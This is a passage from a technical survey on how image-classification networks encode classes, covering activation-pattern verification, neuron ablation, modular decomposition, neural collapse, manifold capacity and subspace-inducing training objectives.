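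A handful of neurons can also separate a class from the other points in the data without enclosing it, so a good one-versus-rest classifier can still be too loose to work as a one-class detector. In d dimensions, it takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries to close off a region on every side. Five neurons with 768 inputs therefore accept some vectors arbitrarily far from any tench, although real images may not produce such vectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that m neurons can approximate a smooth convex region of r dimensions with an error that shrinks at least as fast as m^(−2/(r−1)). Halving this bound takes twice as many neurons in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in 21.

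### Patterns of on and off states

A detector can also require some neurons to be off. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a class by a *neural activation pattern*, which marks every hidden neuron in the network as required to be on (1), required to be off (0), or allowed to be either (\*). In a network with four hidden neurons, an image matches the pattern ⟨1, 0, \*, \*⟩ if it turns the first neuron on and the second off, regardless of the other two.

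To get a pattern for the 3s, one can run all the training 3s through the network and fix each neuron that is in the same state for at least 99% of them. This gives a description of typical 3s but no guarantee about what the network will answer. The guarantee comes from a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that every input x matching the pattern satisfies

F₃(x) > F_k(x) for every other digit k

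where F₃(x) is the network's output score for 3. If the verifier succeeds, no matching image can get any other answer. If the pattern alone is not enough for a proof, one can add a second condition, that no pixel differs by more than a set amount from some reference image. Geng and colleagues accept either kind of proof, but the second covers only images near the reference.

Patterns taken directly from the training images usually fix more neurons than a proof requires. Geng and colleagues shrink them by freeing one neuron at a time and rerunning the verifier. If the proof still works, the neuron stays free; otherwise, it is fixed again. If no run times out, the result is *minimal*, meaning that freeing any more neurons would break the proof. It is not necessarily the smallest possible pattern, since testing the neurons in a different order can produce a different one. If a run reaches the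 five-minute limit, the neuron stays fixed, so the pattern may contain neurons that the proof doesn't require.

The main experiment used an MNIST network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, 1,024 in all. The table shows the patterns for three digits before and after shrinking. Coverage is the share of the digit's test images that match the pattern.

| Digit | Neurons fixed at first | Coverage | Neurons fixed after shrinking | Coverage |
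|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 71.5% | 480 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 70.1% | 491 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 75.2% | 506 | 97.5% |

Freeing neurons raises coverage because an image must meet every condition to match. If 751 neurons each had an independent 1% chance of being in the wrong state, only about one image in 2,000 would match. In practice, the neurons tend to match or miss the pattern together, but over a quarter of the test 0s still failed at least one condition of the first pattern.

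The search needs one run of the verifier per fixed neuron. Freeing random groups of neurons instead took only 25 to 33 runs, but left 532 to 562 neurons fixed and covered about 93% of the test images. A third method starts from *adversarial examples*, images altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. If an altered 0 differs from the 0s' pattern in only one neuron, that neuron must stay fixed, because freeing it would let the altered image match.

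In a small network for diagnosing breast cancer, with four layers of 32 neurons, the minimal patterns for the two classes fixed a smaller share of the neurons, 31 and 32 of the 128. Verification is still impractical for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns from adversarial examples, for five classes in layers with 8,192 neurons. These patterns fixed between 661 and 1,863 neurons and covered 23% to 41% of the test images. They rejected every adversarial example that Geng and colleagues tried, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they would reject others.

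An accuracy of 99% on 10,000 test images estimates accuracy on new images from the same source, but it is weak evidence about images that someone has altered on purpose. A proof holds for every input it covers, including patterns of noise unlike any real photograph. Proofs usually cover only a small box around a reference image, while an activation pattern can cover almost a whole class. Geng and colleagues report that boxes of the largest size used in an annual verification competition contained none of MNIST's test images.

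However, the verifier proves only that the network will classify the image as a 3, which doesn't guarantee that the image is a 3. Suppose a detector accepts every image that matches a pattern for the 3s, and that the proof needed no reference image. Any 8 the detector accepts must then be one that the network also misclassifies as a 3. On the ten digits, the detector therefore cannot make more false acceptances than the network makes errors, so it is a good yes-or-no detector for known classes. The proof doesn't limit false acceptances of other images, such as letters or shoes, because it guarantees only that the network will classify any image matching the pattern as a 3.

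These patterns fix about half the neurons in the MNIST network, whereas Agrawal and colleagues often needed fewer than ten neurons for 90% of full performance. The networks and tasks differ, but we should expect a gap of this kind because a proof must hold even for very unlikely inputs, while an average score can be high despite failures on them. A neuron in the pattern for the 3s is also not necessarily dedicated to that digit, since it can appear in the patterns for several digits, in the same state or in different ones.

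### What happens when neurons are removed

The classifiers that Agrawal and colleagues trained are probes, so they can't show whether the network itself relies on the selected neurons. Researchers can test this by *ablating* a neuron, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring how the network's predictions change. The results of the best-known ablation studies seem at first to conflict about whether class-selective neurons matter.

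Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective a neuron is with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on 3s and 2 on other digits scores 0.5, and one that responds only to 3s scores 1. In networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this index was a poor guide to how much the network's overall accuracy fell without the neuron. Removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing others. They also found that networks that had memorised random labels depended more on individual neurons than networks that generalised well.

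In the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but looked at each class separately. They confirmed that a neuron's selectivity does not predict how much overall accuracy falls when the neuron is removed. However, removing a single neuron could substantially reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity predicted those losses well.

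The two findings are compatible because overall accuracy averages over all classes. In a network with 365 equally common classes, removing a neuron that one class completely depends on would lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or about 0.27 percentage points. Removing an unselective neuron that slightly helps many classes could easily lower it more.

In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ablated some of the 512 neurons (each a filter) in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They tested the network on ski resorts with a balanced set, in which half the images were ski resorts and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

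| Neurons removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network therefore needs these 20 neurons to recognise ski resorts, and they are nearly enough in this layer. Removing just the four most important ones lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

But the four most important of these neurons respond to snow, mountain tops, houses and treetops, which also appear in other scenes, so the group is not specific to ski resorts. Removing the 20 neurons also lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Misclassifying every ski resort would lower it by at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. In this layer, a class seems to depend on a small combination of neurons that it shares with other classes, so a neuron can matter a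 great deal to a class without being a detector for it.

A trained network may use selective neurons without having needed to develop them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training objective that penalises or rewards selectivity. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity to almost zero lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy. A network can therefore represent classes well with hardly any neurons that favour one class, so a search for class neurons could fail even if every class were easy to detect from the whole layer.

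Ablation results can make neurons seem less or more important than they are. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect, even though the network needs one of them. Setting many neurons to zero can also produce activation vectors that no real image would produce, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input to later layers rather than the loss of information about the class.

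### Cutting a network into one module per class

Neurons in one layer are only part of a classifier, because they depend on all the layers before them. Software engineers have tried to extract the rest of the classifier too, by splitting a trained network into *modules*. Each module detects whether an image belongs to one class. Someone who needs to recognise only cats and dogs could then combine the cat and dog modules without training a new network.

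Pan and Rajan split fully connected networks into a module for each class in 2020, and extended the method to convolutional networks in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021). To make a cat module, they run training images of cats through the network and remove every neuron that is inactive for all of them. The remaining network tends to classify every image as a cat because it has lost the neurons that serve only other classes. They therefore also run an equal number of images drawn from the other classes, and restore neurons needed for those images.

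Next, they reduce the output layer to two outputs, "cat" and "not cat". The "cat" output keeps its original weights, and the "not cat" output gets the average of the weights of all the other outputs. Finally, they remove neurons that mainly support "not cat". The whole procedure only selects and averages existing weights, so it requires no training.

Pan and Rajan tested the modules by recombining them. Every module of a network processes the image, and the predicted class is that of the module with the most confident positive output. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the recombined modules in their preferred version were on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than the original networks. The loss ranged from 0.1 points for a ResNet-20 to 6.7 points for a ResNet-32, both on CIFAR-10. Like the smallest-angle rule, this method chooses among known classes, so it doesn't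 test each module by itself.

The modules were also large. Pan and Rajan compare each module with the full network using the *Jaccard index*, the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. Because a module is part of the network, the index is roughly the fraction of the network it keeps. The index averaged 0.63 for the preferred version. On the dataset with 200 classes, a version that removed more lowered it to between 0.30 and 0.43, but accuracy fell from 31.8% to 21.0% for one network.

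Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, obtained much smaller modules by training the choice of weights. Each module has a *mask*, a list with a 1 for every weight it keeps and a 0 for every weight it drops. A layer that normally computes Wᵀx then computes

(W ⊙ M)ᵀx

where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask M. The weights W stay as they were. Every weight also has a score, and the mask keeps the k% of weights with the highest scores. Training adjusts the scores until the module answers the yes-or-no question well. Kingetsu and colleagues also add a small output layer that takes the network's ten class scores and gives the yes-or-no answer, and they train this layer too.

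Their smallest MNIST network has 49 hidden neurons and about 39,000 weights. With k = 10%, a module keeps about 3,900 of those weights. Ten such modules together classified 96.5% of test images correctly, compared with 94.9% for Pan and Rajan's 2020 method. On Fashion-MNIST, the older method was usually slightly better.

They also tested each module by itself, which is more relevant to a yes-or-no detector. In one test, half the images belonged to the module's class and half to the other nine. With k = 10%, accuracy ranged from 91.9% for the 8s to 99.6% for the 1s. The module for the 3s scored 95.2%. It accepted hardly any other digits, so nearly all its errors were missed 3s, and it must have missed almost one in ten of them.

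Kingetsu and colleagues also tested each module on detecting each of the other digits. Accuracy was about 44% to 46%, which they take as a sign that a module handles only its own class. These scores follow directly from the first result. Suppose the module for the 3s works perfectly and the task is to detect 8s. It wrongly rejects all the 8s, which are half the test set. In the other half, one image in nine is a 3, which it wrongly accepts, and it correctly rejects the rest. Its accuracy is half of 8/9, or 44.4%. The modules are good one-versus-rest classifiers for the digits, but these tests included no letters or shoes, and the training used all ten digits.

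### Modules that share their weights

If each class had its own place in the network, the modules should mostly use different weights. Kingetsu and colleagues encourage modules to share weights, so that a combination of them takes up less space, by adding a penalty that pulls each module's scores towards the average over all modules. Without the penalty, two modules that each kept 10% of the network's weights used 17.5% between them, so they shared about a quarter of their weights. With a strong penalty, they used 12.2% and shared more than three quarters.

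With weaker penalties, single modules in the same network averaged about 99% accuracy on the ordinary test images. This suggests that the network contains many possible modules for the 3s, using quite different sets of weights, and that the training objective determines which one is found. There is no reason to single out one of them as the part of the network that detects 3s. The same problem arose with subspaces, where two methods found different subspaces that retained equal amounts of information about gender.

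Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, take the opposite approach and train the whole network so that its classes use different neurons. Their method, MODA, adds three terms to the usual training objective:

- one that raises the cosine similarity between activation vectors of the same class towards 1
- one that lowers the cosine similarity between activation vectors of different classes towards 0
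- one that penalises the sum of the activations, so that few neurons are active at all

The second term has a strong effect in layers that never output negative numbers. The cosine similarity of two activation vectors from such a layer is zero only if no neuron is active in both. For example, (1, 1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 0, 1) but not to (0, 1, 1), because the second neuron is active in both. Pushing the classes towards perpendicular directions therefore also pushes them onto separate sets of neurons, so each class's subspace nearly corresponds to a subset of neurons.

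After training, MODA extracts the neurons that are frequently active for each class. In the best case, modules contained on average 2.1% of the network's weights and overlapped by 1.4%, with no loss of accuracy. Ngo and colleagues developed the method because, they note, even the deeper layers of networks with ordinary training contain many neurons that are active for several classes. MODA therefore shows that a network can have compact class modules, but its results are not evidence that ordinary training produces them.

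| Method | What it trains | Typical share of the network in a module |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Rajan | Nothing | 41–75% |
| Kingetsu and colleagues | Mask and added output layer | 5–20%, set in advance |
| MODA | The whole network | As little as 2.1% |

The networks and datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, methods that involve more training produce smaller modules, so the smallest ones may not have been in the network before that training.

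### Whether a module existed before its mask

Choosing which weights to keep can be enough to train an accurate network. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), Ramanujan and colleagues started with a large network of random weights and trained only a mask, which selects the weights to keep. They found a subnetwork that classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as a trained ResNet-34, a standard network of moderate size. The random weights contained no information about the classes, so all of that information came from the mask.

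Kingetsu and colleagues train their masks with the same algorithm. In their smallest MNIST network, there are about 10^5,500 ways to keep a tenth of the weights, so a mask can store a lot of information about what a 3 looks like. A masked network's ability to detect 3s is therefore weak evidence that the original network had a module for them. Kingetsu and colleagues cite the work on random networks as the inspiration for their method but don't test it on an untrained network for comparison. Comparing their modules with ones from an untrained network of the same size would measure how much the trained weights contribute. If both did equally well, the modules' success would not be evidence of anything the trained network had learned. Untrained networks have already proved to be strong baselines for probes and class subspaces.

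The added output layer is also a problem because it receives all ten class scores, if the mask leaves them in place, and learns how to combine them. Kingetsu and colleagues say that this lets the module outperform the original network on a single class. The layer may, for example, learn to reject an input whenever the score for 8 is high, in which case the module for 3 relies partly on the network's ability to recognise 8s. Dropping the layer and applying a threshold to the masked network's score for 3 would show how much this matters.

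Pan and Rajan's method largely avoids both objections, since it removes neurons according to their activity and trains nothing. But finding a module that keeps most of the network shows little, because the full network can already detect every class. The ski-resort experiment is better evidence that a small part of an ordinary network can be enough for one class. Bau and colleagues trained no new weights or mask, and the network still recognised ski resorts almost as well when they kept only 20 of the 512 neurons in one layer. They did choose those 20 by measuring how much each neuron mattered for ski resorts. The twelve convolutional layers below also remained complete, so the 20 neurons still depended on a large shared network to compute their inputs.

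## How training separates the classes in the hidden layers

Training shapes all of a network's layers together. If it continues long enough, the last hidden layer's activation vectors for each class tend to converge towards a single point, and the points for different classes tend to spread out symmetrically. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this *neural collapse* in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. It is unrelated to *model collapse*, the decline of generative models that train on their own outputs (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026).

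### Neural collapse

Classifiers usually train on the *cross-entropy loss*. For one image this is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If the network gives an image of a 3 a 60% probability of being a 3, it classifies the image correctly, but the loss is still 0.51. Raising the probability to 99% lowers the loss to 0.01. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps changing the weights after the network has classified every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues call this period the *terminal phase* of training.

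Let μ_c be the mean activation vector of class c in the last hidden layer and μ_G the mean over all classes. The *centred mean* of a class is μ_c − μ_G. Neural collapse has four properties:

- The activation vectors of each class converge to μ_c.
- The centred means converge to equal lengths, and every pair of them forms the same angle, which is the widest that all pairs can have at once.
- The output layer's row of weights for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's centred mean.
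- The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the activation vector.

The first two properties imply the others if the output layer is the best one for the given activations. Papyan and colleagues prove this for squared error, and for cross-entropy using an earlier result about the output layer that gradient descent approaches. The step from the third property to the fourth is short. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

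‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2(h − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the class, and the last term is the same for all classes because the centred means have equal lengths. So the nearest mean is the one with the largest middle product, which is what the output layer computes.

The evidence comes from 480 convolutional networks of three types, trained on seven image datasets with many learning rates. For each combination of network type and dataset, Papyan and colleagues examined the network with the best final test accuracy. All four properties strengthened as training continued. Collapse is a matter of degree, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that it begins before the terminal phase.

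These experiments used favourable conditions. The networks had enough parameters to fit nearly all the training labels, every class had the same number of images, and training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks trained on squared error instead of cross-entropy also collapse. Equal class sizes matter more than the choice of loss, because when some classes are much rarer than others, the output weights for the rare classes can merge. Fang and colleagues named this effect minority collapse in 2021.

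### The detector that collapse implies

Scale each centred mean to length one and call the result m_c. With K classes, these vectors sum to zero, because the centred means do and they all have the same length. Let a be the cosine of the angle between any two of them. The squared length of their sum is then

0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)a

because each of the K vectors contributes 1 and each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs contributes a. Solving this gives a = −1/(K − 1). If the angles were all wider, the vectors could not sum to zero.

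A detector for class c can use the score

s_c(h) = m_c · (h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖

With ten fully collapsed classes, every training image of a 3 scores 1 on the 3s' direction and every other training image scores −1/9, or about −0.11. Any threshold between these values separates the 3s from the other digits. One class's direction is therefore enough for a yes-or-no decision, whereas the nearest-subspace rule had to compare all ten scores. This test is still a one-versus-rest classifier, because the score depends on the other nine digits through the global mean μ_G.

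The threshold still matters for images that don't land on a class mean. Suppose an ambiguous image produces a vector midway between the means of the 3s and the 8s. Its score is exactly 2/3 for both classes. With a threshold of 0.5, both detectors accept the image, and with 0.8, both reject it. Fully collapsed training images give no basis for choosing between these thresholds, because none of them scores between 0.5 and 0.8. They also don't show where letters or shoes would land.

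New images of the known classes are a problem too. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that a ResNet-18 that collapsed on the training images of CIFAR-10 didn't collapse on the test images. Some of this is unavoidable because networks misclassify some test images. The ResNet-18 that Papyan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 classified 89.4% of test images correctly, so even if every test image landed exactly on a class mean, 10.6% would land on the wrong one. The ten detectors would then miss an average of 10.6% of the images in their own classes and wrongly accept about 1.2% of the others.

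Stronger collapse does not reliably improve a classifier. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch in 18 of Papyan and colleagues' 21 combinations of network and dataset, but the median gain was only 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points for a DenseNet on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse* describes settings in which stronger collapse on the training data accompanied worse performance on test data and new tasks.

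### Ten classes in nine dimensions

The ten centred class means sum to zero, so the mean for the 3s is minus the sum of the other nine. The ten means therefore span only nine dimensions, and no class has a dimension of its own. With three classes, the centred means would lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart.

A single direction can still be important to one class. Deleting the 3s' direction from every centred activation vector in a fully collapsed layer moves all the 3s to the global mean, which is equally far from every class mean, so the network can't classify them. The other digits keep 80/81 of their squared length, and the network still classifies them correctly. But deleting the directions of the other nine digits also removes the 3s' direction.

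The number of dimensions also depends on centring. Suppose a layer has ten units and each digit activates only its own unit, with strength 1. Without centring, the ten class means are perpendicular and span ten dimensions. Subtracting the global mean takes 0.1 from every coordinate, and the centred means have pairwise cosines of −1/9 and span nine dimensions. The class subspaces of CLAFIC and MASC pass through the uncentred origin, so they can be perpendicular even when the layer has fully collapsed.

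For two classes, centring makes the subspace method fail. The cosine is −1/(2 − 1) = −1, so the centred means point in opposite directions along one line. For example, the means (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). A vector h and its negative −h make the same angle with a subspace, so both classes are at an angle of zero to that line. A detector must use the sign of the projection to tell them apart. This problem disappears with more classes, as the table shows.

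| Number of classes | Cosine between two centred means | Unsigned angle from one class's mean to another's line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 60° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 83.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 89.9° |

A yes-or-no detector, such as a network trained only to answer "3" or "not 3", has two classes, so anyone who fits centred subspaces to its last layer could run into this problem.

### What survives inside a class

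If every 3 produced exactly the same activation vector, the last hidden layer would contain no information about which 3 it was. The measurements of collapse don't establish this. To measure the first property, Papyan and colleagues use

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / K

Σ_W is the covariance of the activation vectors around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the global mean. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but ignores directions in which the class means don't differ. In a layer of 512 units with ten classes, the class means differ in at most nine dimensions, so this number doesn't measure variation within a class in the other 503 or more. A small but nonzero value means that some variation within classes remains even in the dimensions where the class means differ.

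Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested what the remaining variation contains in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023). They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until it appeared to have collapsed. Clustering the activation vectors, without using the original labels, largely recovered the ten classes, and the recovered labels gave 93% accuracy on test images. The network still separated classes that shared a training label, so a class that looks like a single point can still contain distinct subclasses.

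This helps explain how Ketha and Ramaswamy could recover the true digits from networks that had memorised wrong labels. It also affects the choice of class subspace. Once a class has collapsed, a subspace fitted without centring consists almost entirely of the mean direction, so it discards the small variation that separates subtypes. Shin and Kim's distance within the subspace divides by the class's own covariance, which can enlarge this variation.

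### Separation from layer to layer

Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, looked for collapse in earlier layers. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each layer, they measured the share of the total variance that lies within classes,

Tr(Σ_W) / (Tr(Σ_W) + Tr(Σ_B))

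The within-class share of the variance counts variation in every direction. They call a layer collapsed if this share is below about 20%. This condition is weaker than the original one, because the variance within classes can still be about a quarter of the variance between them.

In networks with a collapsed last layer, the share fell below the threshold at some earlier layer and stayed below it in all later layers. Choosing the nearest class mean in these collapsed layers gave about the same answers as the whole network. The means were arranged most symmetrically in the layers closest to the output and less so in the earlier collapsed layers, especially in convolutional networks. The activation vectors of each class spread into more dimensions before the collapse and into fewer afterwards. Rangamani and colleagues suggest that the network first spreads the images out, which makes a boundary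 easier to find, and then keeps the features that best distinguish the classes.

They also tested whether the collapsed layers need training. In a ten-layer fully connected network, they fixed layers 7 to 10 to standard symmetric matrices and trained only the first six. Accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST didn't fall, but it did when they fixed earlier layers as well. So only the first six layers of these networks need to be trained on the data, and a class may be easiest to read in a layer that needed no training.

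Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that in most of their networks the spread within classes fell over the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class means kept widening up to the output. On MNIST and SVHN, even in fairly early layers, assigning each training image to the nearest class mean always gave the same answer as the network. On CIFAR-100, this happened only in the final layers, and the spread within classes didn't clearly decrease during training. A detector for a digit could therefore use an early layer, whereas a detector for a CIFAR-100 class would need a late one, and the class might not be compact even there. Parker and colleagues trained on squared error and measured only training images, so their results don't show how early a detector would work on new ones.

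He and Su proposed a more exact rule in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. If D_l measures the spread within classes relative to the distance between them at layer l, their law is approximately

D_l = ρ^l D₀

with the same factor ρ, less than 1, at every layer. If ρ is 0.6, ten layers reduce the measure to 0.6% of its initial value, and each contributes equally on a logarithmic scale. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that a similar measure falls at least this quickly in networks whose layers only multiply by a matrix, under conditions that include a balance between the weights of successive layers. Those networks can't bend the data, so the proof covers only part of what ordinary layers do.

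The levelling off that Parker and colleagues saw doesn't fit with every layer contributing equally. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) treats equal division as one possible result of training. It models the network as a chain of blocks joined by springs, where the stretch of each spring represents one layer's contribution to the separation. When the layers are strongly nonlinear and training has little randomness, the deep layers contribute more. Higher learning rates, more dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and smaller batches of images all add randomness and change how the separation is divided among the layers. He and Su also stress the need for a suitable learning rate. The law therefore describes many well-trained networks, but not every network that classifies well.

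Classes can separate without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) studied deep belief networks, which learn to model images one layer at a time without labels. On MNIST, the digits became more separate through tens of layers. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) examines separation by layers with random weights, like those in the untrained networks that did surprisingly well in earlier experiments.

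### Why collapse happens

Much of the theory starts from the *unconstrained features model*, which assumes that training can change each activation vector in the last hidden layer directly, as if the earlier layers could produce any vector for any image. The best solution is then the collapsed one, and it is symmetric because nothing in the model distinguishes one class from another. The model also predicts the same geometry for real digits and for random groups of images, so collapse in the last layer is weak evidence that the data form clusters.

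Results from 2025 cover more realistic networks. Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues proved that gradient descent with weight decay leads to collapse in certain wide networks that end in at least two linear layers. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli proved that the best solutions for deep residual networks and transformers with weight penalties are approximately collapsed, though training may not reach them. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) studies the path cross-entropy training takes from special starting weights that make the mathematics manageable. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) studies collapse in the deeper layers of networks that predict numbers instead of classes.

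### How many classes a layer can keep apart

Most hidden layers don't collapse completely, so each class still occupies a region of some size, called a class manifold. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) worked out how many manifolds a linear classifier can separate. Suppose a layer has N units and contains P class manifolds, each labeled +1 or −1 at random. The classifier separates them if a flat boundary through the origin puts every whole manifold on the correct side. The *manifold capacity* is the largest ratio P/N at which such a boundary almost always exists, when P and N are large.

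If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, so a layer of 512 units can handle about 1,024 classes. At the other extreme, each manifold is an endless flat sheet of D dimensions. The boundary can't cross any sheet, so it must run parallel to all of them. This uses up PD of the N dimensions and leaves N − PD in which to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives

P/N = 2 / (1 + 2D)

With D = 10, the layer can separate only about 48 classes. Real class manifolds have limited size, so their capacity lies between these extremes.

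Chung and colleagues call the point on each manifold that most constrains the boundary its *anchor point*. This point moves when the other manifolds rotate, and averaging over its positions gives the manifold's effective radius and dimension. The radius is measured relative to the distance from the origin to the manifold's centre. The capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension.

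The radius R and the dimension D together determine how far the ball extends towards a random boundary. The vector perpendicular to the boundary has D components of similar typical size within the ball's D dimensions. Their combined length grows like √D, so the ball's extent towards the boundary grows like R√D. Capacity is high when R√D is well below 1 and low when it is well above 1. For 25 dimensions, the change happens at a radius of around 0.2. A class with few dimensions can therefore be as hard to separate as a class with many, if its radius is large enough.

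This calculation assumes that the manifolds are oriented randomly and independently. In a real layer they are usually correlated, for instance because all the activation vectors share a direction, so fewer classes fit. In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues found that capacity rose from the early to the late layers of trained image networks, while the manifolds' radius, dimension and correlations with one another fell. This description of separation is broader than collapse because it also applies to classes that never shrink to points.

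A class detector needs to separate one manifold from all the others, rather than split them into two random halves. For single points, Chung and colleagues report that capacity grows roughly like 1/(f |log f|) when f, the fraction of manifolds with the rarer label, is small. Going from one class in ten to one in a thousand raises this expression from about 4 to about 145. For larger manifolds, rarity helps only if fR² is well below 1, which limits the radius to about 30 for one class in a thousand and about 3 for one in ten. If fR² is large, capacity stays close to 1/D, however rare the class is.

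A rarer class is therefore more likely to have a perfect boundary, although a detector that makes some errors will have lower precision on it. Capacity measures whether a perfect boundary exists for the manifolds in the layer, and finding that boundary requires examples of every manifold. Like the few-neuron detectors, the boundary separates the class from the others but does not enclose it.

### Training that gives each class a subspace

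Instead of relying on cross-entropy to produce a useful geometry, one can train for class subspaces directly. Yu, Chan and colleagues proposed *maximal coding rate reduction* for this purpose in 2020. It scales every activation vector z to length one and measures how widely a set of them spreads by

R(C) = ½ log det(I + (d/ε²)C)

where C is the average of zzᵀ over the set, d is the number of units and ε is a chosen precision. R approximates the amount of information needed to store a typical vector to that precision. Training maximises R for all the images together minus the average of R within each class, weighted by class size. The images as a whole should fill many directions, while each class fills few.

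With two equally common classes in a two-unit layer and d/ε² = 8, the objective is zero if both classes lie along the first axis, because the whole set then has the same spread as each class. If the second class moves to the second axis, the whole set has C = diag(½, ½) and R = ½ log 25, while each class still has R = ½ log 9. The objective rises to ½ log(25/9), or about 0.51, so perpendicular classes are better.

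The objective also rewards variety within a class. In a layer of four units with the same ε, its value is about 0.78 when two classes each occupy one axis and 1.02 when each fills its own plane evenly. The objective therefore spreads each class across a subspace, whereas neural collapse would leave it at a point. Subtypes within a class can then stay distinct while the class remains perpendicular to the others.

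Yu and colleagues found that networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy than networks trained on cross-entropy when some labels were wrong. The main drawback is the amount of computation. Each training step computes one determinant for the whole set and one for each class, so 100 classes require 101 determinants, and the computation for each grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. The variational method described earlier was developed to address this problem.

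A cheaper approach assigns the subspaces in advance. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, divide the last hidden layer's units into equal blocks, one per class. With 512 units and 100 classes, each class gets five units, and the remaining 12 belong to no class. Training then minimises

cross-entropy + λ × (average of h_j² over the units j outside the class's block)

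with λ set to 3. For an image labelled as class 1, the penalty pushes the other 507 units towards zero but leaves the five in its block free to vary. Computing it takes one pass over the units of each image, so the extra cost is negligible, apart from the search for a good λ.

Samanta and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and on 100 classes of ImageNet, with 0% to 90% label noise. They discarded the output layer and trained a linear probe on the frozen activations. The table gives the probe's accuracy in per cent. The contrastive method adds a different penalty to cross-entropy, one that pulls together altered versions of the same image and pushes different images apart.

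| Label noise | CIFAR-100: cross-entropy | Contrastive | CCAR | ImageNet-100: cross-entropy | Contrastive | CCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.46 | 75.65 | 75.69 | 77.64 | 79.84 | 80.62 |
| 50% | 70.11 | 74.84 | 75.15 | 75.68 | 79.56 | 80.42 |
| 90% | 52.74 | 72.34 | 74.21 | 69.08 | 79.50 | 79.98 |

Most of the large gain over cross-entropy at 90% noise doesn't seem to require class subspaces. The contrastive penalty assigns no units to classes, yet it provides 91% of the improvement on CIFAR-100 and 96% on ImageNet-100. The comparison also uses probes, so it measures how well the classes can be read out, not how accurately the trained networks themselves classify.

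The blocks were only partly separate. If every image had activated only its own five units, 99% of the activations would have been zero. The actual share of zeros was about 58% on CIFAR-100 and 28% on ImageNet-100, compared with about 11% and under 2% for cross-entropy. Some of the remaining activations may be tiny, since a squared penalty shrinks activations without necessarily making them zero. On CIFAR-100, the variance between classes was 2.44 times the variance within them, up from 0.77 times with cross-entropy, so the penalty made the classes more compact relative to the distances between them.

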